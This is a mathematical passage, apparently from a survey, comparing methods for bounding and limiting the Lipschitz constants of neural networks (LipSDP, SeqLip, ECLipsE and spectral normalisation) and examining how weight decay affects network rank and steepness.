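A ReLU network computes the same function if its weights are rescaled to $D_1W_1$, $D_2W_2D_1^{-1}$ and $W_3D_2^{-1}$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are positive diagonal matrices, and its biases are rescaled to match. Kuang and colleagues use a standard optimiser to choose the diagonal entries that minimise the product of the rescaled weights' spectral norms. Every choice of $D_1$ and $D_2$ gives a valid bound, so the optimiser doesn't have to find the best one. The method also works for other activations with slopes between $-1$ and $1$. The rescaled network may then compute a different function, but the bound still holds because the slopes of an activation layer form a diagonal matrix and diagonal matrices commute. Kuang and colleagues add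 that rescaling can give nearly the same bound as the semidefinite methods when the network was trained with an adaptive optimiser.

The other methods are easiest to compare on a very small network:

$$f(x)=\rho(3x)-\rho(2x).$$

This equals $\rho(x)$, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The spectral product is $\sqrt{13}\times\sqrt2\approx5.10$, and optimal rescaling lowers it to 5, the sum of the absolute products of weights.

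Scaman and Virmaux designed SeqLip to deal with misaligned directions. The method takes the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$ of each matrix and, for the matrices between the first and the last, splits $\Sigma$ into two square roots. This makes the network's Jacobian a product of factors that each contain one activation layer. SeqLip maximises the norm of each factor over all possible activation slopes and multiplies the results. The small example has only one factor. Its two neurons have four on/off patterns, which give slopes of 0, 3, $-2$ and 1, so the bound is 3.

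The number of patterns doubles with every neuron, so exact SeqLip is practical only up to about 20 neurons per layer. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the best slopes by gradient ascent and, if necessary, keep only the 200 largest singular values. On the two-input networks in the table above, SeqLip lowered the bound by a factor of 1.5 for 4 layers and 7.8 for 10. On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the approximate version lowered it from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. But gradient ascent may miss the maximum and give a result that is too small, so the approximate version provides only an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. Its error was at most 1% wherever they could check.

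**Absolute values.** For the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, one can replace every weight with its absolute value, multiply the matrices, and take the norm only once at the end. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le\big\||W_K|\cdots|W_2||W_1|\big\|\le\|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\|W_1\| .$$

This is the sum over routes from the previous section in matrix form. For the ∞-norm, it takes very little computation, since one only has to pass a vector of ones through the absolute matrices and take the largest output. In the misaligned example it gives the exact answer, 10. It doesn't work for the Euclidean norm, because taking absolute values can change a spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, but taking absolute values of its entries raises the norm to 2.

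Absolute values remove all cancellation between weights of opposite sign. Pintore and Després recover some of it with a technique of Combettes and Pesquet, which writes the slopes of each ReLU layer as $\tfrac12(I+Z)$, where $Z$ is diagonal with entries between $-1$ and 1. Wherever the identity $I$ appears, the matrices on either side multiply with their signs intact. With one hidden layer, this gives

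$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|+\tfrac12\big\||W_2||W_1|\big\| .$$

For the small example, this bound is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot5=3$. In the example with $d$ alternating neurons, $W_2W_1=0$ and the bound is $d/2$, which equals the Lipschitz constant for the worst biases. But the number of terms doubles with every hidden layer, so ten hidden layers need 1,024 terms and 50 would need about $10^{15}$.

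**Semidefinite programs.** The spectral product uses only the fact that an activation never increases distances. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid also never decrease when their input increases, so their slopes lie between 0 and 1. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes use of this. Suppose the input changes by $\Delta x$, the input of neuron $i$ by $\Delta u_i$ and its output by $\Delta h_i$. A slope between 0 and 1 means that

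$$\Delta h_i\,(\Delta u_i-\Delta h_i)\ge0 .$$

With one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for weights $\lambda_i\ge0$ and the smallest $\gamma$ such that

$$\|\Delta x\|_2^2-\tfrac1\gamma\|W_2\Delta h\|_2^2\;\ge\;2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta h_i(\Delta u_i-\Delta h_i)$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$. The right-hand side is never negative for a real change in the input, so the output changes by at most $\sqrt\gamma\,\|\Delta x\|_2$. Finding the best $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma$ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time.

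In the small example, $\lambda_1=1/9$, $\lambda_2=1/6$ and $\gamma=9$ work, because the left side minus the right side is then

$$\Big(\Delta x-\tfrac13(\Delta h_1+\Delta h_2)\Big)^2+\tfrac19\Delta h_2^2 .$$

The bound is $\sqrt9=3$. LipSDP can't give a smaller one here, because its inequalities allow the first neuron to have slope 1 while the second has slope 0.

Syed and Hu show that the product of spectral norms corresponds to one particular choice of the $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma$, so the bound from the best choice is never looser than the product. LipSDP with a separate $\lambda_i$ for each neuron also handles rescaling automatically. A version with one $\lambda$ per layer takes less computation but does not handle rescaling. The main problem is that the program involves every neuron in the network at once, which makes it too slow for wide, deep networks.

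ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), breaks the program into one small problem per layer. Starting with $M_1=I$, it chooses a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ for each layer and computes

$$M_{k+1}=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k .$$

Each $M_k$ defines a distance between inputs of layer $k$, and no layer increases the distance between two inputs when it is measured with $M_k$ before the layer and $M_{k+1}$ after it. The final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $WM^{-1}W^\top$, where $W$ is the last weight matrix and $M$ is the last $M_k$.

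A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no semidefinite solver. It sets $\Lambda_k$ to the identity divided by the largest eigenvalue of $W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top$. In the small example, this gives a bound of about 3.67. Syed and Hu multiply this $\Lambda_k$ by a number $c$ between 0 and 2, and the best $c$ for the example, about 1.67, lowers the bound to 3.05. They also propose formulas that replace eigenvalues with sums of absolute entries, because the sums are faster to compute, and a formula that first subtracts a diagonal matrix. All these formulas give valid bounds, so one can compute several and keep the smallest.

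The gains are modest. For an MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, the best of the new formulas lowered the bound from 18.79 to 17.32. For a random network with 100 layers, the best one lowered it from 74.57 to 67.64. The best formula differed between the two networks, and a value of $c$ that improved the bound on MNIST made it worse on the deep random networks.

### What semidefinite methods miss, and when to use a local bound

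LipSDP and related methods let each neuron's slope take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and they ignore biases. Their bounds are therefore at least as large as the steepest slope that any combination of active and inactive neurons would give, even a combination that no input produces. For the inactive neuron above, they still give at least one million. For the $d$ alternating neurons, LipSDP gives $d/2$ even when all the biases are equal and the true constant is 0. Kuang and colleagues point out that such errors can multiply from layer to layer, so the looseness can still grow exponentially with depth. They mention an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that reduces some of these errors by combining semidefinite programs with an exponential-time search.

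A local bound can be tighter than a global one because it only has to hold for inputs in a chosen region. A common method computes, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron's input can take in that region. In a ReLU network, a neuron has slope 1 if its input is always positive and slope 0 if its input is always negative. The slope is uncertain only for the remaining neurons. If every neuron's slope is known, the network is affine on the region and the norm of its Jacobian is the exact local constant.

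This method handles both of the failures above. In the inactive-neuron example, $y$ is never negative, so the input of the second neuron is never positive and the bound is 0, even when the region is the whole line. For the $d$ alternating neurons with all biases equal to 1, every neuron is active when $x$ is between 5 and 6, and their slopes sum to exactly 0.

Local bounds get worse as the region grows, because more neurons become uncertain and the computed ranges grow wider than the true ones at each layer. Kuang and colleagues note that the method becomes uninformative for large regions, but that for small enough regions the local constant is computable to any accuracy in polynomial time. Xu and Sivaranjani published a local version of ECLipsE in 2026.

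A local bound is usually the better choice when the question concerns small changes to a particular input, as in most robustness tests, or when all inputs lie in a known range. It is the only option for a transformer with standard attention, which has no finite global constant. However, each new region needs its own computation, whereas a global bound needs only one and holds for every input. This matters, for example, when a network's outputs become its next inputs. If the global constant is below 1, any two trajectories move closer together at every step. A local bound below 1 proves this only if the trajectories never leave the region.

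## What penalising layerwise norms in training favours

The methods in the previous section measure a trained network. One can also add the block norms to the training loss, so that training balances accuracy on the data against the size of the norms.

### The training problem and the form of its solutions

For training examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$, Parhi and Nowak study the problem

$$\min_{f^{(1)},\dots,f^{(L)}}\;\sum_{n=1}^N \operatorname{loss}\big(y_n,f(x_n)\big)+\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^L\|f^{(\ell)}\|_{\mathscr R\mathrm{BV}^2},$$

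where $f=f^{(L)}\circ\cdots\circ f^{(1)}$. The designer fixes the number of blocks $L$, the number $d_\ell$ of coordinates that block $\ell$ outputs, and the penalty strength $\lambda>0$. Otherwise a block can be any function with a finite norm, including functions that no finite network computes.

Their main theorem is that this problem always has a solution made of finite blocks. Each block has the familiar form $V\rho(Wx-b)+Cx+c$, and block $\ell$ needs at most $N d_\ell$ neurons. Mathematicians call a result of this type a representer theorem. The proof has four steps:

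1. Pick any list of blocks and let $T$ be its total of loss and penalty. A list that does better can't contain a block with norm above $T/\lambda$, so the search only has to cover blocks of bounded norm. A compactness argument then shows that a minimum exists.
2. Feed the training inputs through a minimising list and record what enters and leaves each block. This gives $N$ input–output pairs per block.
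3. Each block must have the least norm of all functions that fit its recorded pairs. Otherwise, swapping in a cheaper function would lower the penalty and leave the loss unchanged.
4. Among the least-norm functions through $N$ points, there is always one with at most $N$ neurons per output coordinate. Swap it in for each block.

The skip connection $Cx$ appears in the solution because the norm measures the affine part of a block separately from its kinks. The matrix that joins two blocks, $W^{(\ell+1)}V^{(\ell)}$, has rank at most $d_\ell$, because everything that passes between the blocks goes through $d_\ell$ coordinates. The designer chooses $d_\ell$ in advance, so the rank bound isn't evidence that training favours low rank.

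The limit on neurons is high, at 6 million per block with MNIST's 60,000 training images and 100 coordinates between blocks. Parhi and Nowak leave open whether fewer would be enough. They also point out that the training problem is nonconvex and that their theorem doesn't establish whether any algorithm solves it.

Parhi and Nowak remark that the penalty essentially penalises a bound on the Lipschitz constant. But the product bound multiplies the norms, while the penalty adds them. Parhi and Nowak also allow penalties of the form $\psi_0\big(\sum_\ell\psi_\ell(\|f^{(\ell)}\|)\big)$ with increasing convex functions $\psi$, and list the product of path norms as one of these. Their condition doesn't cover the product, because turning a product into a sum requires logarithms, which are concave. The proof would fail at Step 1, because a small product doesn't stop a single block from having a huge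 norm.

### From block norms to squared weights

For finite blocks without biases or skip connections, Parhi and Nowak suggest keeping only the path norm of each block, $\sum_k\|v_k\|_1\|w_k\|_2$. Minimising squared weights gives the same result. For any $a,b\ge0$,

$$\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)\ge ab,$$

with equality exactly when $a=b$. This is the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and it follows from $(a-b)^2\ge0$. Take $a=\|v_k\|_1$ and $b=\|w_k\|_2$. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes $a$ and $b$ but not their product or the function, so one can always make them equal. Therefore

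$$\min_{\text{rescalings}}\;\tfrac12\sum_k\big(\|v_k\|_1^2+\|w_k\|_2^2\big)=\sum_k\|v_k\|_1\|w_k\|_2 .$$

For example, for the neuron with $w=(3,4)$ and $v=2$, half the sum of the squared weights is $\tfrac12(4+25)=14.5$. Rescaling $w$ and $v$ so that each has norm $\sqrt{10}$ lowers this to 10, the neuron's path norm.

This is how a penalty on squared weights can remove neurons altogether. Halving the size of a neuron's kink lets both of its weights shrink by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which halves their penalty. The penalty is therefore proportional to the size of the kink, so shrinking the kink by a given amount lowers the penalty by the same amount however small the kink already is.

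For one hidden layer and one output, this is ordinary weight decay with the biases left out. Ongie and colleagues quote a formula of Savarese and colleagues for its exact effect on functions of one variable. If the network has no skip connection, the least half-sum of squared weights that represents $f$ is

$$\max\Big(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\Big).$$

The first term is the second-order total variation. The second term charges for a steep linear part.

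### Where ordinary weight decay differs

With several outputs, Parhi and Nowak's penalty squares the sum $\|v_k\|_1$ of a neuron's absolute output weights, whereas weight decay sums the squares of those weights. By the same inequality, weight decay on a single block minimises $\sum_k\|v_k\|_2\|w_k\|_2$, the norm of Shenouda and colleagues. The two penalties agree if every neuron feeds only one output. Parhi and Nowak note that one could build networks this way and use plain weight decay, but then outputs could not share neurons.

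The full block norm also differs from weight decay in the affine part, where the norm adds absolute values and weight decay squares the entries of the skip matrix. Parhi and Nowak propose penalising the absolute entries of $C$ and $c$ directly, which is easier to implement but isn't the same quantity as the norm's affine terms. For $\rho(x)$, the skip matrix is zero, while the norm's affine terms add 1. Both versions bound the Lipschitz constant. If weight decay includes the biases, it controls the F1-norm instead, as Jacot and colleagues show with the same inequality.

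In a deep network, the effect of weight decay also depends on whether the matrix $A$ between two hidden layers is stored whole or as two factors. Ordinary weight decay on $A$ penalises the sum of its squared singular values. In the block form, $A=WV$, and weight decay applies to each factor. Over all factorisations of $A$, the minimum of $\tfrac12(\|W\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2)$ is the nuclear norm of $A$, the sum of its singular values. Jacot and colleagues attain this minimum by taking the singular value decomposition of $A$ and giving each factor the square roots of the singular values. A singular value of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum of squares but 0.1 to the nuclear norm, so the factored form penalises weak directions much more heavily.

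The derivations above treat weight decay as a penalty term in the loss. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *Spectral Weight Decay* that, for plain stochastic gradient descent, this is equivalent to shrinking the weights in a separate step, up to a rescaling of the penalty strength. The equivalence fails for adaptive optimisers, so the derivations don't strictly apply to AdamW, the usual choice for large models, which shrinks the weights separately.

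### How a sum controls a product

The geometric mean of $L$ non-negative numbers is at most their arithmetic mean. If the block norms are $N_1,\dots,N_L$, then

$$N_1N_2\cdots N_L\le\Big(\frac{N_1+\dots+N_L}{L}\Big)^L .$$

A bound on the penalty gives a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but training can lower the penalty while raising the product of the norms. For example, if two norms change from 1 and 9 to 4 and 4, their sum falls from 10 to 8 while their product rises from 9 to 16.

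Rescaling between blocks removes some of this mismatch. Suppose two blocks have norms 8 and 2. Halving the first block's output and doubling the second block's input weights leaves the function unchanged but makes both norms 4, so their sum falls from 10 to 8 while their product stays at 16. This works exactly for blocks without biases or skip connections, because scaling such a block's input or output scales its norm by the same factor. With biases, the norm's affine terms don't scale this way.

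A minimiser of the penalty has already made every such improvement, so its blocks all have the same norm. The least sum for a given product $P$ is then

$$L\,P^{1/L}\approx L+\ln P\quad\text{for large } L.$$

In a deep network the penalty therefore grows only with the logarithm of the product bound. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared Frobenius norms. For $L$ matrices whose Frobenius norms have product $P$, the smallest possible sum is $L\,P^{2/L}$, or about $L+2\ln P$. The table shows how much each penalty rises when the product doubles from 16 to 32.

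| Blocks or matrices | Least sum of norms, $P=16$ | Least sum of norms, $P=32$ | Rise in the sum of norms | Rise in the sum of squared norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 768 |
| 2 | 8 | 11.3 | 3.3 | 32 |
| 10 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 0.74 | 1.6 |

At a fixed penalty strength, a steep function incurs a much smaller penalty in a deep network than in a shallow one. A slightly better fit to the data can offset the penalty added by doubling the bound.

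### What counts as smooth

The penalty measures kinks inside each block, and adds them up. It isn't a measure of how much the whole network bends. The tent map shows how far apart these can be:

$$T(x)=2\rho(x)-4\rho\big(x-\tfrac12\big).$$

The function $T$ rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2, then falls back to 0 at $x=1$ with slope $-2$. Its path norm is $2+4=6$. Because $T(0)=T(1)=0$, the affine terms add nothing, and the full norm is also 6.

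A chain of ten copies produces a zig-zag with 1,024 straight pieces, because each copy folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length.

| Quantity | Ten tent maps in a chain |
| --- | --- |
| Sum of block norms (the penalty) | 60 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 1,024 |
| Product bound, $6^{10}$ | about 60 million |
| Second-order total variation on $[0,1]$ | about 2.1 million |

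The last figure is the total size of 1,023 kinks, each a slope change of 2,048. A single block computing the same function would have a penalty at least that large, about 35,000 times the chain's. For comparison, ten blocks that each pass one number through unchanged have a total penalty of 10. The tent chain has six times that penalty and is 1,024 times as steep. Each further copy adds 6 to the penalty, doubles the slope and quadruples the total size of the kinks.

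Part of the looseness comes from making the tent flat for negative inputs. If inputs stay between 0 and 1, the block $2x-4\rho(x-\tfrac12)$ computes the same tent with norm 4. The product bound for ten copies falls to about 1 million, but the function is just as jagged.

Even within one block, a fit with fewer kinks doesn't always have a lower penalty. One can fit the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$ with a single kink of size 2 at $x=1.5$, with two kinks of size 1 at $x=1$ and $x=2$, or with a curve that follows $(x-1)^2$ between 1 and 2 and is straight on either side. All three have second-order total variation 2. The representer theorem guarantees that some solution has few kinks, but other solutions may have more, or be curved.

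### Experiments with learned activations

Aziznejad and colleagues put a penalty of this kind into practice for their networks with learned activations. They minimise the loss plus

$$\mu\sum_l\|W_l\|_F^2+\lambda\sum_l\sum_n\|\sigma_{n,l}\|_{\mathrm{BV}^2},$$

which penalises the factors of their Euclidean product bound. They prove that some solution has piecewise-linear activations, each with at most as many kinks as there are training examples. So it suffices to train the positions and sizes of finitely many kinks.

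Aziznejad and colleagues also prove that the penalties on neighbouring parts balance at any local minimum. If the activation norms of layer $l$ sum to $S$, and the next weight matrix has squared Frobenius norm $F$ and the same $\mu$, then $\lambda S=2\mu F$. This holds because multiplying the activations by $t$ and dividing the next weights by $t$ leaves the function unchanged, while the penalty becomes $\lambda tS+\mu F/t^2$. At a minimum, the derivative of this penalty at $t=1$ must be zero. They choose $\lambda$ so that the balance holds at the start of training.

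In their main test, networks with one hidden layer train on 1,000 random points and then decide whether a point in a square lies inside a circle of area 2. The activations in their own network start as absolute values and soft-thresholding functions, and each can have up to 21 kinks. After training, they delete kinks as long as the training error changes by less than 1%.

| Activation | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
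| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 10 | 41 | 98.15 |
| LeakyReLU | 10 | 41 | 98.12 |
| PReLU | 10 | 51 | 98.19 |
| Learned, with the BV2 penalty | 2 | 23 | 98.54 |

LeakyReLU has a small slope for negative inputs, and PReLU learns that slope. The accuracies differ by less than half a point, so the main gain is using two neurons instead of ten. The task suits the method unusually well, because a point is inside the circle when $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is small, and two parabola-shaped activations can compute that sum. The comparison also changes both the freedom to learn activations and the penalty on them, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributes.

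With $\mu=10^{-4}$, raising the penalty strength $\lambda$ lowered both the Lipschitz bound and the number of active kinks. The error hardly changed up to about $\lambda=10^{-3}$ and then rose. The balance rule gives $\lambda\approx5\times10^{-5}$ here (the paper prints a value ten times smaller), which hardly affects the error but leaves the bound higher than necessary.

In a network with ten hidden neurons, penalising the plain sum of activation norms gave 98.61% with 66 parameters. Penalising the square root of the sum of squares, which gives a tighter Lipschitz bound, gave 98.39% with 89, so a tighter bound is not always the better penalty. In a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, accuracy rose with the number of kinks allowed per activation and then levelled off, typically above the accuracy of ReLU.

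Aziznejad and colleagues warn that their penalty limits how large the true Lipschitz constant can be but doesn't ensure that it is as small as possible. Lowering the bound can even make a function steeper. A zig-zag with slopes 1 and $-1$ and five kinks has second-order total variation 10. Replacing it with $5\rho(x-1)$ halves this to 5 but raises the Lipschitz constant from 1 to 5. Aziznejad and colleagues plot the bound but not the networks' actual steepness, so their experiment doesn't show whether the networks became less steep as $\lambda$ rose.

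### The low-rank account of weight decay

A different line of work starts from the same squared weights and concludes that weight decay in deep networks mainly limits the number of dimensions the network uses. The argument is simplest for a linear network, which computes $Ax$ as a product of $L$ matrices. The least sum of squared weights for a given $A$ is

$$L\sum_i s_i^{2/L},$$

where the $s_i$ are the nonzero singular values of $A$. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a Schatten quasi-norm with exponent $2/L$. With two matrices it is twice the nuclear norm. As $L$ grows, every $s_i^{2/L}$ approaches 1, and the sum simply counts the nonzero singular values, which is the rank. Here is the cost for three linear maps on two coordinates.

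| Map | Lipschitz constant | 2 matrices | 20 matrices | 100 matrices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(x_1,\;x_2)$ | 1 | 4 | 40 | 200 |
| $(1000x_1,\;0)$ | 1,000 | 2,000 | 39.9 | 114.8 |
| $(100x_1,\;0.01x_2)$ | 100 | 200 | 44.3 | 200.8 |

With two matrices, weight decay strongly favours the identity. With 20, it slightly favours a map that is 1,000 times as steep, because that map's rank is lower by one. The third map shows that steepness can add almost nothing to the penalty even at equal rank, because the effects of a large singular value and a small one nearly cancel.

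*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extends the idea to ReLU networks. Let $R(f)$ be the least sum of squared parameters with which a sufficiently wide network of depth $L$ computes $f$ on a bounded region. As $L$ grows, $R(f)/L$ approaches a limit that is at least the largest rank of the Jacobian at any point and at most the bottleneck rank, the smallest $k$ such that $f$ can be computed by compressing the input to $k$ numbers and computing the output from those. The upper bound comes from constructing a network in which a few layers compress the input, a few compute the output, and all the layers in between copy the $k$ numbers. Each copying layer adds $k$ to the sum of squared parameters, and in a deep network these layers account for nearly all of the sum.

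The same reasoning applies to a sum of block norms. The identity on $d$ coordinates has block norm $d$, so every dimension a chain carries through a block adds to the penalty. The low-rank account is therefore compatible with the one based on kinks. It describes the same kind of penalty at greater depth, where carrying information through the blocks adds more to the penalty than kinks do.

Steepness reappears as a correction. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, expands the cost as

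$$R(f)=L\,R^{(0)}(f)+R^{(1)}(f)+O(1/L),$$

where $R^{(0)}$ is the limiting rank. The second term, $R^{(1)}$, is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values, at any point where the Jacobian has rank $R^{(0)}$. This matches the $2\ln P$ in the cost of weight decay above. But it involves the product of the singular values, not the largest one, so a steep direction can hide behind a shallow one, as in the third row of the table.

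Jacot tested the expansion on synthetic data whose true bottleneck rank was 2. The trained networks had lower ranks as depth increased. Among depths that gave the same rank, the final sum of squared weights grew linearly with depth, with a slope equal to the rank, as the formula predicts. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero.

Penalising the norms can favour too low a rank. Any finite training set can be fitted perfectly by a function of rank 1, which maps the inputs to points on a line and then maps each point to the right output. At extreme depth, such a fit has the least norm even if the true rank is higher. Jacot never saw trained networks fit the data with too low a rank, and suggests two reasons. The first is that the function has to change steeply between neighbouring points on the line, which makes $R^{(1)}$ grow with the logarithm of the number of examples.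 This growth outweighs the benefit of lower rank only if the network isn't too deep. The second reason applies at any large depth: a very steep function is also very sensitive to small changes in the weights, and gradient descent with a large learning rate tends not to converge to such functions. Jacot and colleagues rely on the same effect in their later work on compositions, where they use weight decay to control the F1-norms of the blocks and rely on the learning rate to control the Lipschitz constants.

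### Evidence from trained networks

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) attributes the low-rank effect, in a simplified model of classifiers, to low-rank matrices passing a signal through many layers more efficiently. If each of ten matrices has squared Frobenius norm 1, a single direction can pass through all of them at full strength. Splitting that squared norm equally between two directions scales each by $1/\sqrt2$ per layer, or 1/32 overall. However, the paper's low-rank solutions are worse classifiers after accounting for the size of their outputs, and they rarely appear in standard training.

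One reason may be that weight decay is usually too weak. Suppose a direction passes through $L$ layers with strength $a$ in each. The loss increases each strength at a rate proportional to $a^{L-1}$, because the other $L-1$ layers multiply its effect, while weight decay reduces it at a rate proportional to $a$. With three or more layers, a weak enough direction therefore shrinks to zero and a strong one persists. The threshold between them falls as weight decay gets weaker, so with little decay almost every direction is above it. This fits an experiment in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), which trained fully connected networks on a regression dataset with four levels of weight decay. The weights aligned with the features and showed a low-rank bias at $10^{-3}$, but did not align at $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ or zero.

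Attention in language models contains products of two matrices with no activation in between, which allows a direct test of the nuclear-norm penalty that the theory predicts for such products. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. In a model with 1 billion parameters, more decay consistently lowered the rank of the attention products, but the usual setting of 0.1 left them nearly full rank. At 1.0, the rank of the query–key product, which determines where each token attends, fell by about half, while the value–projection product, which determines what information passes on, stayed close to full rank. In a second model family, its rank barely changed at settings up to 1.0, then collapsed at higher settings, along with performance.

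Andriianov and colleagues compared ordinary weight decay with a direct penalty on the nuclear norm of every weight matrix. An ordinary decay step multiplies all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. The nuclear-norm step subtracts roughly the same amount from each, which reduces the small ones by a larger proportion. They trained a language model with 500 million parameters using each method, then replaced the weight matrices with low-rank versions, allowing the validation loss to rise by up to 4%. The model trained with the nuclear-norm penalty shrank by a factor of 1.89, and the one trained with ordinary decay by 1.14. The small reduction in the second model suggests that ordinary decay had not produced strongly low-rank matrices.

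The theory and the experiments are compatible because the theorems describe networks that minimise the penalised loss, and large models generally don't train for long enough, or with enough weight decay, to reach that minimum. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the proven links between weight decay and low rank hold in idealised settings. Han and colleagues add that when a language model sees its training data only once, weight decay serves mainly to keep optimisation stable. We therefore can't safely assume that weight decay at the usual settings has made a large model low-rank or given it a small Lipschitz constant. Someone who needs a small constant has to penalise it much more directly, or impose a hard limit on each layer's norm.

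## Building networks whose layers cannot exceed a set norm

To impose a hard limit, a designer first chooses a target $L^*$ for the network's Lipschitz constant. If each matrix and activation in a network has a constant of at most 1, then by the composition rule the whole network does too. Multiplying its output by $L^*$ gives a network whose constant is at most $L^*$. Most work on hard limits therefore concerns 1-Lipschitz networks and enforces the limit in one of three ways.

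| Approach | What training does | When the limit holds | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | Adds a measure of the norms to the loss | Only when a check confirms it | No guarantee during training |
| Projection | Shrinks oversized matrices after each step | After every step | The gradient ignores the shrinking |
| Parameterisation | Learns a free matrix $\theta$ but uses $\Phi(\theta)$, whose norm never exceeds 1 | Always | Computing $\Phi$ at every training step |

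In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that $\Phi$ usually adds no further computation after training, because one can compute $\Phi(\theta)$ once and store it.

### A penalty that aims at a chosen bound

With a penalty of fixed strength, one can't tell in advance which Lipschitz bound training will produce. Kuang and colleagues adjust the strength as training proceeds. They minimise

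$$\text{loss}+\mu K,\qquad K=\|W_K\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2,$$

and every 200 steps they multiply $\mu$ by $K/L^*$. If the product is twice the target, the penalty doubles, and if it is half the target, the penalty halves. So $\mu$ stops changing only when the product equals the target.

In practice the product fluctuates around the target, so one has to save a copy of the network from a point in training when the product was below it. In one reported run, the final network's product exceeded the target by 0.23%. A classifier can be brought back to the target by dividing all its outputs by 1.0023, which doesn't change its predictions.

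For ReLU networks, limiting the product of the layers' norms allows the same functions as limiting each layer's norm separately. Rescaling can shift norm from one matrix to another without changing the function, so three matrices whose norms multiply to 8 can each be given norm 2. This isn't true for activations whose shape depends on the scale of their input, such as sine.

### Dividing by the spectral norm

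The best-known parameterisation is spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training GANs. The network learns $W$ but uses $W/\|W\|_2$, with power iteration estimating the norm. Henry Gouk and colleagues used the same division as a projection. After each training step they replace $W$ by

$$\frac{W}{\max(1,\|W\|_2/\lambda)},$$

which changes the matrix only if its norm exceeds the limit $\lambda$.

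Both methods shrink all singular values by the same factor. The matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$ has singular values $3\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt5$, so dividing it by its spectral norm changes them to 1 and 1/3. The layer's Lipschitz bound is now 1, but the layer shrinks vectors in one direction to a third of their length.

That loss builds up with depth. Backpropagation passes the gradient back through every matrix and activation. In a 1-Lipschitz network none of these can lengthen the gradient, so any length lost at one layer is never recovered. If each of 50 layers keeps 90% of the gradient's length, only about 0.5% remains after all 50. The network is then far less steep than its limit allows, and its early layers learn slowly.

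### Orthogonal and almost-orthogonal layers

One remedy is to make all singular values equal to 1. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal and preserves every length. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if a network with norm-1 matrices has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, every matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function.

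They compute the nearest such matrix with an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. In its simplest form, it repeats

$$W\;\leftarrow\;W\Big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\Big).$$

Each repetition turns a singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. This leaves 1 unchanged and, over five repetitions, moves 1/3 to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.999. Anil and colleagues use two or three repetitions per training step and at least 15 at the end. Stopping early is fairly safe for the bound, because the result never exceeds 1 in size when $s$ is at most 2. However, it loses some gradient in directions whose singular values have not yet reached 1.

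Parseval networks, an older method, add the penalty $\tfrac\beta2\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ to the loss. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on this penalty alone, with the right step size, is exactly the same Björck iteration used in parameterisations. But each training step also follows the gradient of the original loss, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal.

The Cayley transform gives an orthogonal matrix without repetition. It takes the skew-symmetric matrix $B=\theta-\theta^\top$ and computes

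$$\big(I+\tfrac12B\big)\big(I-\tfrac12B\big)^{-1}.$$

As Luo and colleagues note, the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that has $-1$ as an eigenvalue. In two dimensions, it produces every rotation except the half-turn, but no reflections.

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid both repetition and matrix inverses. They divide column $i$ of $\theta$ by

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j|(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}|}.$$

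The new matrix has norm at most 1 by Gershgorin's theorem, a standard result on eigenvalues. If the columns of $\theta$ are already perpendicular, each new column has length 1 and the new matrix is orthogonal. For the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, AOL gives the identity, whereas spectral normalisation gives entries 1 and 0.1.

Another way to keep the matrices orthogonal is to change the optimiser. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) moves each matrix along the surface of orthogonal matrices, which avoids the extra computation of a parameterisation.

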